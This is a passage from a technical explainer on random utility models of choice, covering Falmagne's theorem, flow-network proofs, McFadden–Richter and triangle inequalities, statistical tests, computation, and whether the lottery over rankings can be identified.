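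### Flow in equals flow out

The first step is to show that the flow into each set equals the flow out of it. For every D other than the empty set and the full set,

Σ K(x, D) over all x in D = Σ K(y, D ∪ {y}) over all y outside D.

In the running example, the two arcs into {a, c} carry 15/60 and 5/60, and the single arc out of it carries 20/60. The arc into {c} carries 35/60, and the two arcs out of it carry 15/60 and 20/60.

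To prove this in general, write out the left side and group the terms by menu. Each menu E that contains D contributes (−1)^|E∖D| times the frequency with which the chooser takes some member of D from E. That frequency is 1 minus the frequency with which the chooser takes something else from E. The 1s cancel, because as many menus add an even number of alternatives to D as add an odd number. This leaves

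−Σ (−1)^|E∖D| p(y, E),

summed over every y outside D and every menu E that contains both D and y. Compared with D ∪ {y}, the menu E adds one alternative fewer than it does compared with D. This reverses the sign, and the remaining terms for each y are exactly K(y, D ∪ {y}).

The argument assumes only that the frequencies on each menu add up to one, so the flows balance even when no lottery can produce the frequencies. In that case, some of the flows are negative.

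The total flow is also one. On the full set, K(x, X) equals p(x, X), and these probabilities sum to one, so the arcs into X carry a total of one. Flow is conserved at every set in between, so the arcs out of the empty set carry the same total.

### Splitting the flow into paths

Now suppose that no polynomial is negative. We can find a path by starting at the empty set and following any arc with positive flow. The set this arc leads to has positive inflow, so at least one arc with positive flow leaves it. Each arc adds one alternative, so we reach the full set after n steps.

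The path we have found corresponds to a ranking. We give that ranking a weight equal to the smallest flow on the path, then subtract this amount from every arc along the path. No flow becomes negative, and every set still has equal inflow and outflow. We then repeat the procedure. Each round empties at least one more arc, so no flow remains after at most n·2^(n−1) rounds. The weights add up to the total flow, which is one, so they form a lottery over rankings. Doignon and Saito present this step as a special case of the flow decomposition theorem, a standard result about networks from around 1960.

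In the running example, we can start with the path for abc, whose three arcs carry 35, 20 and 30 sixtieths. The smallest is 20, so abc gets weight 20 sixtieths, and subtracting it leaves 15, 0 and 10 on the arcs. The path for bac then has flows of 15, 15 and 20, so bac gets 15 sixtieths. Repeating this gives acb 10, cab 6, bca 5 and cba 4, and leaves no flow. These are the weights we found from the waiting times.

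With three alternatives, the order in which we pick the paths makes no difference, because each path's middle arc belongs to no other path. With four or more, two paths can meet at a set in the middle, and we can swap the parts that follow it, so different lotteries can sometimes produce the same flow.

We still have to check that the lottery produces the frequencies we started from. The chooser takes x from D whenever x and everything below it make up a set E that contains D. The probability of this is the sum of K(x, E) over all such E. When we write each K(x, E) in terms of choice frequencies, p(x, F) appears once for every E between D and F, with the sign (−1)^|F∖E|. These terms cancel by the same binomial argument as before, except when F = D, so the sum is p(x, D), which completes the proof.

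### Falmagne's construction

Falmagne's own proof builds the lottery from the best alternative downwards. In *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, Colonius (2020) calls the proof "ingenious" and identifies this construction of the ranking probabilities as an important part of it.

The construction works one place at a time. The first alternative in the ranking is x with probability p(x, X). Once we have drawn the top few places and the alternatives in D are left, the next alternative is x with probability

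K(x, D) / Σ K(y, D), summed over all y in D.

The weight of a ranking is the product of these probabilities. In the running example, a comes first with probability 1/2. Of the remaining b and c, b comes next with probability 20/(20 + 10) = 2/3. The ranking abc therefore has weight 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, as before.

In terms of the network, Falmagne sends the flow from the full set down to the empty set. At each set, he divides it among the arcs in proportion to their polynomials, regardless of the path the flow took. Inflow equals outflow at D, so the amount that reaches D is the sum of the polynomials K(y, D), and the amount that goes to x is K(x, D). Both proofs depend on this balance. Falmagne's construction always gives the same lottery, while the lottery from Fiorini's proof can depend on which paths we pick.

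If every polynomial is strictly positive, Falmagne's construction gives every ranking a positive weight, because each weight is a product of positive fractions. Conversely, if every ranking has a positive weight, every polynomial is strictly positive, because each is the sum of the weights of one or more rankings. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) records this equivalence.

The softmax rule passes Falmagne's test for any number of alternatives. Its waiting-time lottery gives every ranking a positive weight, so every polynomial in the test is positive. Falmagne's construction returns the same lottery, because once only the alternatives in D are left to rank, x comes next with its softmax frequency p(x, D), regardless of the order of those already ranked.

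### Three alternatives

With three alternatives, regularity is enough to guarantee a lottery. There are twelve polynomials, but six of them can never be the only ones that are negative. The three for the full menu are choice frequencies, which cannot be negative. The three for single alternatives are the flows into {a}, {b} and {c}, and each equals the flow out of that set, which is a sum of two polynomials for pairs. This leaves the six polynomials for pairs. For these,

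K(a, {a, b}) = p(a, {a, b}) − p(a, {a, b, c}),

and regularity says precisely that this difference is not negative.

Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023), in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives*, prove the corresponding result for any number of alternatives. With data on every menu, we only need to check the inequalities for menus that have more than one alternative but not all of them. They also prove that each of these inequalities is necessary, because it can fail while all the others hold. For four alternatives, this leaves 24 of the 32 polynomials to check.

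With three alternatives, regularity makes the pair frequencies upper limits on the frequencies in the full menu. In the running example, a's frequency on the full menu can be at most 3/5, b's at most 2/5 and c's at most 1/4. Any three frequencies within these limits that add up to one come from some lottery with those pair frequencies. The softmax frequencies of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 qualify, but so do 3/5, 2/5 and 0.

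In the three-ranking cycle, the limits fully determine the choice frequencies from the full menu. Each alternative wins one of its pairs only 1/3 of the time, so it can be chosen from the full menu at most 1/3 of the time. Since the three frequencies must sum to 1, each must be exactly 1/3.

Most tables of choice frequencies on three alternatives would need negative weights on some rankings, even though a lottery has as many free numbers as the data. The weights on the six rankings add up to one, so five are free, and the data also consist of five free numbers, one for each pair and two for the full menu. Suppose we pick a table at random, with each pair frequency uniform between 0 and 1 and the full-menu frequencies uniform over all triples that add up to one. If the full-menu frequencies of a, b and c are α, β and γ, regularity requires p(a, {a, b}) to lie between α and 1 − β, an interval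 of length 1 − α − β = γ. The intervals for the other two pairs have lengths β and α, so the table satisfies all three constraints with probability αβγ. The average of this product over all triples is 1/60, so one random table in sixty comes from a lottery over rankings.

### Four alternatives

If every Block–Marschak polynomial is non-negative, regularity holds, because the drop in x's frequency when z joins the menu D is the sum of K(x, E) over all sets E that contain D but not z. But with four alternatives, regularity no longer guarantees that every polynomial is non-negative. The following frequencies for x, y, z and w are a counterexample.

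| Menu | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y, z, w} | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| {x, y, z} | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| {x, y, w} | 0.4 | 0.2 | – | 0.4 |
| {x, z, w} | 0.2 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| {y, z, w} | – | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On every menu of two, the chooser takes each alternative half the time.

These frequencies satisfy regularity. For y, z and w, the frequency on each menu of three is the same as on the full menu. For x, it rises from 0 on the full menu to 0.2 or 0.4 on the menus of three. All frequencies on menus of three are below 0.5, so they rise again on the pairs. But

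K(x, {x, y}) = 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 = −0.3.

To see the contradiction without the formula, suppose a lottery did produce the table. Then x would beat y in half of all draws. In 40% of draws, x would beat both y and z, and in 40% it would beat both y and w. Both groups lie within the 50% of draws in which x beats y, so they must overlap in at least 30% of draws. In the overlap, x beats every other option, so the chooser would take x from the full menu at least 30% of the time, but in the table the chooser never takes x from that menu.

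Adding either z or w to {x, y} lowers the choice frequency of x by 10 percentage points, while adding both lowers it by 50. This is consistent with regularity, which requires only that adding options never raises the frequency of an existing one.

In the network, the arcs out of {x, y} carry

K(z, {x, y, z}) = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and K(w, {x, y, w}) = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

The total flow into {x, y} must therefore also be zero. One of the two arcs into it carries K(y, {x, y}) = 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the other carries −0.3. The flows balance, but we cannot split them into paths with positive weights. In a lottery, a total of zero would mean that z and w are never the top two alternatives, so both arcs would carry zero.

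We also cannot repair the table by changing only the full-menu frequencies, because no lottery can produce its frequencies on the menus of two and three options. For K(x, {x, y}) to be non-negative, x would need a frequency of at least 0.3 on the full menu. But its frequency on {x, z, w} is 0.2, so by regularity it can have at most 0.2 on the full menu.

### Best and worst choices

The inequalities are no longer sufficient if the chooser names both the best and the worst alternative on each menu. We can form an alternating sum for these choices too, using the probability that the chooser names a as best and b as worst. If a lottery produces the choices, the sum for a menu D is the probability that D consists of exactly a, b and everything that ranks between them, so it cannot be negative.

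In 2020, Colonius extended Falmagne's method to this case and presented a theorem that non-negative sums are also sufficient. Colonius (2024) reports in *A technical note on finite best-worst random utility model representations* that Doignon later showed they are not sufficient when there are four or more alternatives.

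## What can be tested when only some menus are observed?

Falmagne's theorem requires choice frequencies for every menu, but few experiments collect them all. Ten alternatives form 1,013 menus with at least two members, but many studies offer only the 45 pairs.

Each Block–Marschak polynomial uses frequencies from all larger menus, so we may be unable to compute it when a menu is missing. Suppose we know how the canteen customer chooses between any two of soup, salad and pie, but have never seen the customer choose from all three. The polynomial for soup on {soup, salad} is soup's frequency on that pair minus its frequency on the full menu, which we don't know. The full menu appears in every polynomial, so we cannot compute any of them.

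Falmagne's conditions can still test the random utility model if, for every menu we observe, we also observe all the larger menus that contain it. Kono and colleagues credit this result to McFadden. Data on all menus with three or more alternatives meet this requirement, but data on pairs alone do not, because the larger menus are missing.

Sometimes the menus are known but the frequencies of certain alternatives are not. A city may know how many commuters take the bus or the train, but not how many walk or drive. For such data, Kono and colleagues give a finite, non-redundant list of inequalities. These require the polynomials to be non-negative and also restrict how they balance. One of the balance conditions implies that if the trains stop running, the bus's share can rise by at most the train's former share. Researchers often combine the unobserved alternatives into a single "outside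 option", but this can miss other balance conditions.

### Filling in the missing menus

Frequencies on any collection of menus come from a lottery over rankings exactly when we can fill in frequencies for the missing menus so that no polynomial is negative. If a lottery fits the observed menus, it also gives frequencies for the missing ones, and the completed table passes Falmagne's test. Conversely, if some completed table passes, then by Falmagne's theorem some lottery fits the whole table, including the observed menus.

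If we observe every pair from three alternatives, only the full menu is missing. By regularity, each alternative's frequency in the full menu can be at most the smaller of its two pair frequencies, so we can fill in the menu if and only if these three limits add up to at least one. In the earlier example that no lottery could produce, a beats b and b beats c with frequency 0.9 each, while a beats c with frequency 0.6. The limits for a, b and c are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to only 0.8, so the menu cannot be filled in.

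### Averages of rankings

We can also describe the admissible frequencies using only the observed menus. They are still the weighted averages of the zero-one tables for the n! rankings, with each table restricted to those menus. The set of all such averages is called the *convex hull* of the tables.

For pairs, we can shorten p(a, {a, b}) to p(a, b). With three alternatives, the six rankings give the following tables:

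| Ranking | p(a, b) | p(b, c) | p(c, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| acb | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bac | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bca | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cab | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cba | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we treat the three numbers in each row as coordinates, the rankings are six of the eight corners of a cube. The other two corners, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), would require cyclic preferences. The convex hull of the six rankings is the cube with these two corners cut off.

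### McFadden and Richter's condition

In 1990, the economists Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter published a condition that applies to any collection of menus. Write down a list of choices: x₁ from the menu D₁, x₂ from D₂, and so on up to x_k from D_k. The list can include the same choice more than once. For each ranking, count how many of the listed choices it would make. The condition is that for every such list,

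p(x₁, D₁) + p(x₂, D₂) + ... + p(x_k, D_k) ≤ the largest count for any ranking.

The canteen's decoy example violates this condition. Customers chose the large bowl of soup with frequency 0.6 when the menu was the pie, the small bowl and the large bowl, and they chose the pie with frequency 0.5 when the menu was only the pie and the large bowl. A ranking that picks the large bowl from the first menu places it above the pie, so it cannot pick the pie from the second. Since no ranking can make both choices, the two frequencies can add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.1.

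Every lottery satisfies the condition, because the left side is the average number of listed choices consistent with the drawn ranking, and an average cannot exceed the maximum.

To prove the converse, suppose that some frequencies lie outside the convex hull. A flat surface then separates them from the hull, so we can give each choice a weight such that the weighted sum of the observed frequencies is larger than the weighted sum for any ranking. We can adjust the weights slightly to make them fractions while keeping this sum larger, then multiply by a common denominator to make them whole numbers. If a menu has negative weights, we can add a large enough whole number to the weights of all its alternatives. This raises every weighted sum by the same amount, because the frequencies on a menu add up to one and each ranking makes exactly one choice from it. Once no weight is negative, listing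 each choice as many times as its weight gives a list that violates the condition.

Lists can be of any length, so the condition consists of infinitely many inequalities, though Kono and colleagues note that some are redundant.

### The triangle inequality for pairs

Experiments on language models usually offer two options at a time. For three alternatives, the most useful list is a over b, b over c, and c over a. We have already seen that a ranking makes at most two of these choices, so

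p(a, b) + p(b, c) + p(c, a) ≤ 2.

The three-ranking cycle, with its frequencies of 2/3, reaches this bound. Reversing the cycle gives p(b, a) + p(c, b) + p(a, c) ≤ 2, which is equivalent to requiring the original sum to be at least 1. These two bounds cut the two corners off the cube.

The condition is called the *triangle inequality* because we can rewrite it as

p(c, a) ≤ p(c, b) + p(b, a).

If we treat these frequencies as distances, going directly from c to a is never longer than going through b. The snack-food frequencies satisfy the inequality, with a sum of 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81.

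For up to five alternatives, the triangle inequalities are sufficient as well as necessary, provided each frequency lies between 0 and 1. Si established this numerically for four and five alternatives. Five alternatives form ten triples with two inequalities each, so there are twenty inequalities to check.

With six alternatives, frequencies can satisfy every triangle inequality without coming from a lottery over rankings. Call the alternatives a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃. Suppose that each b always beats the two a's whose numbers differ from its own, and that in every other pair each alternative wins half the time. In any ranking the lottery draws, at most one a can beat the b with its own number. If a₁ beat b₁ and a₂ beat b₂, the ranking would have to place a₁ above b₁, b₁ above a₂, a₂ above b₂, and b₂ above a₁, which is impossible. The frequencies with which the three a's beat their own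 b's can therefore add up to at most 1 under any lottery, but here each is 1/2 and they add up to 1.5.

More alternatives bring further inequalities, and according to Si, their number grows exponentially. Mathematicians have sought a complete list without redundancies since the 1980s, and Kono and colleagues describe the problem as still open.

### Why pairs are a weak test

Data on pairs alone test the lottery model much less strictly than data on every menu. With three alternatives, the two slices each remove a pyramid with a volume of 1/6 from the cube of possible pair frequencies, so a lottery can produce three pair frequencies picked at random two times out of three. When we also picked the frequencies on the full menu at random, a lottery could produce the table only one time in sixty.

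Data from pairs also cannot show how adding an alternative affects choices. A chooser who violates regularity because of decoys may still have ordinary pair frequencies. In the earlier four-alternative table that no lottery could produce, each alternative in every pair was chosen half the time. A lottery that gives all 24 rankings equal weight produces the same pair frequencies, so an experimenter who offered only pairs would have found nothing wrong.

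An experimenter testing for a lottery over rankings should therefore include some menus with more than two options. A triangle inequality violation in the pair frequencies is enough to reject the model, but even if the pair frequencies satisfy all the triangle inequalities, the model could still fail on menus of three.

### Allowing for sampling error

An experiment only estimates the choice frequencies, so the estimates can fall outside the admissible set by chance. If the true frequencies are those of the three-ranking cycle, the estimated sum will exceed 2 in about half of large samples. We therefore need to know whether a violation is larger than chance would explain.

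The usual test finds the point in the admissible set closest to the observed frequencies, which is called *projecting* them onto the set. If p̂ stands for the observed frequencies, the distance is

d(p̂) = the smallest value of √Σ(p̂(x, D) − p(x, D))² over all admissible p,

where the sum runs over every alternative in every observed menu. If we count each pair only once, the calculation for three alternatives is short. Suppose that p(a, b), p(b, c) and p(c, a) are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 in the data. Their sum is 0.2 too high, so we subtract a third of this from each. The closest admissible point is about (0.83, 0.83, 0.33), and the distance is 0.2/√3, or about 0.12.

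Whether 0.12 is a lot depends on the sample size. Suppose the closest admissible point gives the true frequencies, and all trials are independent. The sum would then be at least 0.2 too high in about one in four experiments with ten trials per pair, but in only about one in 400 with a hundred trials per pair.

With more menus, the admissible set has too many faces and edges for such a simple calculation, so researchers use the *bootstrap*. They resample the data with replacement and use the variation between samples to estimate how large the distance could be by chance. Si explains that the standard bootstrap is invalid here because the distribution of the distance changes abruptly depending on where the true frequencies lie. If they are well inside the set, the distance is almost always zero in large samples. If they lie on a face, it is positive about half the time, and on an edge its distribution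 is different again.

The economists Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye solved this problem with a test for consumer demand, published in 2018, in which budgets take the place of menus. Their test also uses the distance to the admissible set, but its bootstrap slightly tightens the set's constraints.

Si and Chang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on computation, use a different bootstrap, called the *numerical delta method*. It magnifies the sampling errors so that the new samples reach the nearby faces of the set. Let N be the sample size and p̂* the frequencies in a new sample. With the settings that Chang and colleagues chose, each new sample gives the number

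N^(1/3) × [d(p̂ + N^(1/6)(p̂* − p̂)) − d(p̂)].

If N is 1,000, this magnifies the errors by a factor of about 3.2. The p-value is the share of new samples in which this number is at least √N × d(p̂). A small p-value means chance would rarely produce a distance this large, so we reject the model. In large samples, the method rejects a true model no more often than intended, wherever the true frequencies lie in the admissible set.

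### Why the test is hard to compute

Each new sample requires another projection, and the obvious way to compute one is to list all n! rankings of the n alternatives. Chang and colleagues calculate that for thirteen alternatives, with only menus of two, storing the rankings would take about 61 gigabytes, even at one bit per comparison.

Chang and colleagues prove that deciding whether given frequencies belong to the admissible set is *NP-hard*. An algorithm that always did this in time that grew polynomially with the size of the data would also provide a fast way to solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found one.

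The proof uses the linear ordering problem, which assigns a weight to each comparison between two alternatives and asks for the ranking that satisfies comparisons with the largest total weight. Computer scientists already knew that this problem is NP-hard. Finding the right side of McFadden and Richter's condition for a list of pairwise choices requires solving the same problem. By a general result about convex sets, we could turn a fast test for membership into a fast method for finding the best ranking.

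In 2021, Smeulders and colleagues published a *column generation* method that avoids listing every ranking. It starts with a few rankings and finds the mixture of them that is closest to the data. It then searches for the ranking that would most reduce the remaining gap, adds it to the mixture, and repeats until no ranking helps. Finding the next ranking takes most of the time, because each round requires solving another version of the linear ordering problem or a generalization of it.

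### Faster algorithms

Chang and colleagues speed up the test by treating the frequencies for unobserved menus as unknowns. This lets them use the network and the polynomials from Falmagne's theorem even when the data contain only pairs. For 25 alternatives, there are about 419 million polynomials, far fewer than the about 1.6 × 10²⁵ rankings.

Their first algorithm keeps column generation but finds the next ranking by searching for the best path through Fiorini's network. Suppose we are building a ranking from the bottom and have just added x to reach the set D. The ranking will then choose x from every observed menu that contains x and lies inside D, so we can calculate how much the step helps close the gap, whatever the order of the alternatives below x. The best path to D is therefore the best path to one of the sets just before it, plus one step. The algorithm computes the best path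 to every set with one member, then every set with two, and so on. A graphics processor can handle all sets of the same size in parallel. With 35 alternatives, one search took about 7 seconds, compared with 2,067 seconds for the older method.

Another algorithm works with the polynomials directly. It adjusts the frequencies for all menus in repeated rounds, alternating between fitting the data and making the polynomials non-negative. Each round is fast because we can compute all the polynomials for an alternative by going through its rivals one at a time. For each rival, we update the number for every menu without it by subtracting the current number for the same menu with the rival added. In the running example, a starts with the frequencies 1, 3/5, 3/4 and 1/2 on {a}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. The step for b changes the number for {a} to 2/5 and the number for {a, c} to 1/4. The step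 for c then changes the number for {a, b} to 1/10 and the number for {a} to 2/5 − 1/4 = 3/20, which is the polynomial we found before.

The path algorithm works best when the data cover few menus, such as only pairs, and the polynomial algorithm works best when they cover at least about 1% of all menus. With 20 alternatives and between 0.1% and 5% of the menus, the polynomial algorithm took less than 15 seconds per projection, while the older methods often failed to finish within a day. Such data are easy to collect from language models, and Chang and colleagues tested two models on 8,807 menus in about two minutes per model.

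The path algorithm also made a large test on human choices practical. The data came from a pilot study of choice overload, the tendency to fall back on a default when there are too many options. The study had 24 options plus a default and covered 301 menus. With 10,000 bootstrap samples, the best older method took 57 hours and the new one took about 25 minutes. Part of the speedup came from hardware, because the new algorithm ran on a graphics card and the older one on 24 processor cores. The p-value was 0.139, so the test did not reject a lottery over rankings.

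Including all 25 alternatives may have made the test more sensitive. Chang and colleagues repeated it on 1,000 random subsets, each with twelve options and the default, leaving out the full menu to make the comparison fair. The p-value was 0.143 with all the alternatives, but above 0.42 for half of the subsets.

Memory limits how many alternatives the new algorithms can handle, because the number of sets doubles with each additional alternative. On a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, the polynomial algorithm can handle up to 24 alternatives and the path algorithm up to 35. The older form of column generation does not have this limit, but it can be slow: on one set of pairs from 35 alternatives, it had not finished after a week, while the path algorithm took about two hours.

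## Can the lottery be recovered from the choices?

If choice frequencies pass Falmagne's test, at least one lottery over rankings fits them. Only one fits when there are three alternatives and data on every menu, but infinitely many may fit when there are four or more alternatives. These lotteries can differ in how many rankings they contain, and some have no ranking in common.

### Fishburn's example

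In 1998 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn published an example with four alternatives. Consider a *matched* lottery that gives weight 1/2 each to abcd and badc, and a *crossed* lottery that gives weight 1/2 each to abdc and bacd. All four rankings place a and b above c and d, so both lotteries make the same choices:

| Menu | Choice under either lottery |
|---|---|
| Contains both a and b | a half the time, b half the time |
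| Contains a but not b | always a |
| Contains b but not a | always b |
| {c, d} | c half the time, d half the time |

This covers all eleven menus with at least two alternatives. However, the lotteries differ in which tastes go together. In the matched lottery, every draw that places a above b also places c above d, while in the crossed lottery every such draw places d above c.

If we mix the two lotteries equally, all four rankings have weight 1/4 and the choice frequencies stay the same. The same frequencies therefore fit a lottery over two rankings and a lottery over four.

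The uncertainty matters if we want to know how common a ranking is. In *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, Caradonna and Turansick (2026) imagine voters who compare high-speed rail (a), buses and subways (b), congestion pricing (c) and bike lanes (d). The weights on their rankings are 1/4 for abcd, 1/4 for badc, 3/8 for abdc and 1/8 for bacd. Suburban commuters hold the ranking abdc, and a planner wants to use straw polls on every menu to find their share of the population.

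In the polls, 5/8 of voters prefer a to b and 5/8 prefer d to c. The commuters are the voters with both preferences. They make up at least 5/8 + 5/8 − 1 = 1/4 of voters and at most 5/8. Any share in this range fits the polls, so the planner cannot tell whether the commuters are a quarter of the voters or a majority.

### Paths that exchange their remaining parts

The network from the proof of Falmagne's theorem shows why this happens. Each ranking is a path that adds the worst alternative first. The two rankings in the matched lottery follow the paths

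abcd: ∅ → {d} → {c, d} → {b, c, d} → {a, b, c, d}

badc: ∅ → {c} → {c, d} → {a, c, d} → {a, b, c, d}

Both paths pass through {c, d}. Two arcs enter this set and two leave it, each carrying a flow of 1/2. The choice frequencies determine the flow on every arc, but not which incoming flow continues along which outgoing arc. If the two paths swap the parts that come after {c, d}, they become the paths of bacd and abdc, which make up the crossed lottery.

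*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) proves that the lottery that fits the frequencies is unique if and only if no two paths with positive flow branch. Two paths *branch* if they enter the same set by different arcs and later separate, either at that set or after sharing some arcs. With three alternatives, paths cannot branch, because a set with one member has only one arc leading in and a set with two members has only one arc leading out.

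Caradonna and Turansick describe the exchange directly in terms of rankings. If two rankings have the same top k alternatives, in any order, exchanging everything below the top k produces two new rankings. An equal amount of weight is then moved from each original ranking to the two new ones. They call this a *Ryser swap*, after a mathematician who studied a similar operation on tables of zeros and ones.

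A swap leaves every choice frequency unchanged. If a menu includes any of the top k alternatives, the choice depends only on the order of those k. Otherwise it depends only on the order of the rest. The swap changes which upper order is paired with which lower order, but not how often each upper or lower order occurs.

Caradonna and Turansick prove that swaps account for all the ambiguity. If two lotteries have the same frequencies on every menu, a finite sequence of swaps turns one into the other. We can see why by building the target lottery one ranking at a time:

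1. Pick a ranking r that has weight m in the target lottery. Both lotteries have the same flow on every arc, so every arc on r's path carries at least m in the starting lottery too.
2. In the starting lottery, paths with a total weight of at least m use r's first arc, and paths with a total weight of at least m use its second. All of them pass through the set between the two arcs, so we can exchange their remaining parts there until a weight of m uses both arcs.
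3. Do the same at each later set on r's path, until a weight of m follows the whole path.
4. Set this weight aside in both lotteries. The flows that remain are still equal, so we can repeat the procedure with the next ranking in the target lottery.

Getting from one lottery to another with the same choice frequencies can take more than one swap. In an example with six alternatives, Caradonna and Turansick show that equal weights on abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe give the same frequencies as equal weights on abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef. To get from the first lottery to the second, we first exchange what follows a and b in abcdef and baefcd, which gives abefcd and bacdef. The ranking bacdef is in neither lottery, so we then exchange its last two places with those of cdbafe, which gives bacdfe and cdbaef.

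### How many components?

The softmax rule never has a unique lottery when there are four or more alternatives. As Turansick points out, its lottery gives every ranking positive weight, so every path has positive flow and some of the paths branch. Suppose the softmax weights of a, b, c and d are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The waiting-time lottery gives the ranking abcd a weight of 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3, or about 13%. It gives abdc about 6.7%, bacd about 11.4% and badc about 5.7%. A swap that moves equal weight from abdc and bacd to abcd and badc can raise abcd by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the reverse swap can lower it by up to 5.7 points. The weight on abcd, the ranking that matches the fixed utilities, can therefore be anywhere between 7.6% and 20%.

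The number of components can vary too. Suppose a chooser picks every alternative on a menu equally often. With four alternatives, a lottery with equal weight on all 24 rankings fits these frequencies. So does a lottery with equal weight on only the twelve rankings that can be reached from abcd by an even number of exchanges of two alternatives. These twelve include both rankings in the matched lottery, and the other twelve include both in the crossed lottery. The same is true for every choice of the top two alternatives, so swapping matched and crossed pairs can move all the weight to either group of twelve. No lottery on fewer than twelve rankings fits, because there are twelve ways to fill the first two places and the frequencies require each to have positive probability.

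Turansick shows that, when we observe choices from every menu, we can learn which rankings occur only if we can also learn their weights. If more than one lottery fits the choices, those lotteries don't all use the same set of rankings.

With data on pairs alone, the ambiguity is much greater. If the chooser picks each alternative in every pair half the time, the data fit a lottery with equal weight on one ranking and its reverse, but also a lottery with equal weight on all n! rankings. With ten alternatives, the first lottery has 2 components and the second has 3,628,800. Data from larger menus would distinguish them. Given the full menu, the chooser only ever takes one of two alternatives under the first lottery, but takes each of the ten with frequency 1/10 under the second.

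Even with three alternatives, choices from pairs do not determine the lottery. In the running example, data on every menu give abc a weight of 20 sixtieths. If we had only the pairs, we would know that a beats b in 36 sixtieths of draws and b beats c in 40 sixtieths, so the weight of abc would be at least 16 sixtieths. To find an upper limit, we add the frequencies of a over b, b over c, and c over a, which come to 36 + 40 + 15 = 91 sixtieths. The rankings abc, bca and cab each make two of these choices, and every other ranking makes one, so the total exceeds 60 sixtieths by the combined weight of those three rankings. That weight is 31 sixtieths, so abc can have at most 31. One lottery that fits the pair data gives abc 16 sixtieths, and another gives it 31.

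### Components that have no ranking

The components of a mixture need not be rankings. Suppose one chooser always takes a over b, b over c and c over a, and another always makes the opposite choices. Neither chooser has a ranking. If each makes half the choices, every alternative wins half the time in every pair. An equal mixture of the rankings abc and cba would give the same frequencies.

Data on larger menus do not remove the problem. In an example from *Irrational Random Utility Models*, half the diners at a restaurant prefer chicken to steak, the other half prefer steak to chicken, and all of them rank frogs' legs last. We can replace them with two other kinds of diner in equal numbers. One takes chicken when the only other dish is steak, but switches to steak when frogs' legs are also on the menu. The other makes the opposite choice from each of these menus. The choice frequencies are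 the same on every menu, although none of the new diners follows a ranking.

The replacement fails if we change the proportions slightly. Suppose 51% of the original diners rank chicken first and 49% rank steak first. Then 51% take chicken from the full menu and 51% take it when the menu has only chicken and steak, so at least 2% do both. Since nobody takes frogs' legs, this 2% must rank chicken first, then steak, then frogs' legs.

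*Irrational Random Utility Models* generalizes this argument. Let M be the number of menus with at least two alternatives. For each ranking r, we leave out the menu of r's two worst alternatives and add up the frequencies with which r's highest-ranked alternative is chosen from each of the other M − 1 menus. Choosers without rankings can produce all the frequencies if and only if this sum is at most M − 2 for every ranking.

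The necessity of the condition is easy to show. Anyone who makes r's choice on all M − 1 menus must follow either r or the same ranking with its last two places swapped. A chooser without a ranking therefore makes at most M − 2 of these choices, and so does a population of such choosers on average. The harder part of the proof shows that the condition is sufficient.

The running example satisfies the condition. For abc, the three frequencies are 1/2, 3/5 and 3/4, which add up to 1.85, less than the limit of 2. The sum is the same for acb and smaller for the other rankings. The following population of 60 choosers reproduces the softmax frequencies exactly:

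| Number of choosers | {a, b, c} | {a, b} | {a, c} | {b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | a | b | a | b |
| 15 | a | a | c | b |
| 20 | b | a | a | c |
| 9 | c | b | a | b |
| 1 | c | a | a | b |

For example, 15 + 20 + 1 = 36 of the 60 choosers take a over b, which gives the required frequency of 3/5. Every chooser in the table violates regularity, because each takes an alternative from the full menu but rejects it in at least one pair. These violations cancel out, so the population as a whole satisfies regularity.

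*Irrational Random Utility Models* proves that the condition also holds for every lottery in which no ranking has a weight above 1/4. If a lottery gives every ranking positive weight, at least part of the population could be choosers without rankings. If instead the sum for some ranking exceeds M − 2, the excess is a lower limit on the share of choosers who do have a ranking. With 51% and 49% of diners, the sum is 0.51 + 0.51 + 1 = 2.02, which gives the 2% we found directly.

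A mixture of choosers without rankings can be easier to recover than a lottery over rankings. If abcd has weight 1/4 and badc has weight 3/4, we can move some of the weight to abdc and bacd without changing the choice probabilities, so the lottery over rankings is not unique. But the sum for badc is exactly M − 2, so the mixture of choosers without rankings is unique, apart from how each of them chooses between the two worst alternatives in badc.

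The components can also be decision procedures. *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) describes choices between two gambles as a mixture of twelve simple rules. Some compare the gambles' extreme outcomes or their most likely outcomes, and others focus on differences that stand out or on possible regret. Each rule either selects one of the gambles or doesn't apply. The rules' weights depend on features of the menu, so this is not a random utility model, and its choices need not satisfy the triangle inequality.

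Seror can recover the weights because each rule's recommendations are known in advance. Suppose three rules apply to a group of menus with the same features, so their weights are constant across the group. If only one rule recommends the left-hand gamble on some menu, the frequency of that choice equals the rule's weight. If a different rule is the only one to recommend the left-hand gamble on another menu, we can find its weight in the same way. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, reach a similar conclusion for populations of unobserved behavioural types, which we can recover exactly when the types behave differently enough.

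Seror tested the rules on choices13k, a collection of human choices from thousands of pairs of gambles. The rules predicted choice frequencies with a mean squared error of 0.0117, compared with 0.0222 for a neural network based on expected utility and 0.0114 for the best model, a more flexible neural network called Mixture of Theories. The rules also predicted choices well in a separate data set, where the accuracy of Mixture of Theories dropped sharply. These results are good evidence that the rules capture something systematic about the choices, but weaker evidence that people switch among these particular rules, because Seror chose the list beforehand and the method only divides the weight among the rules on it. About half the weight went to rules that represent inattention.

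### Restricting the rankings

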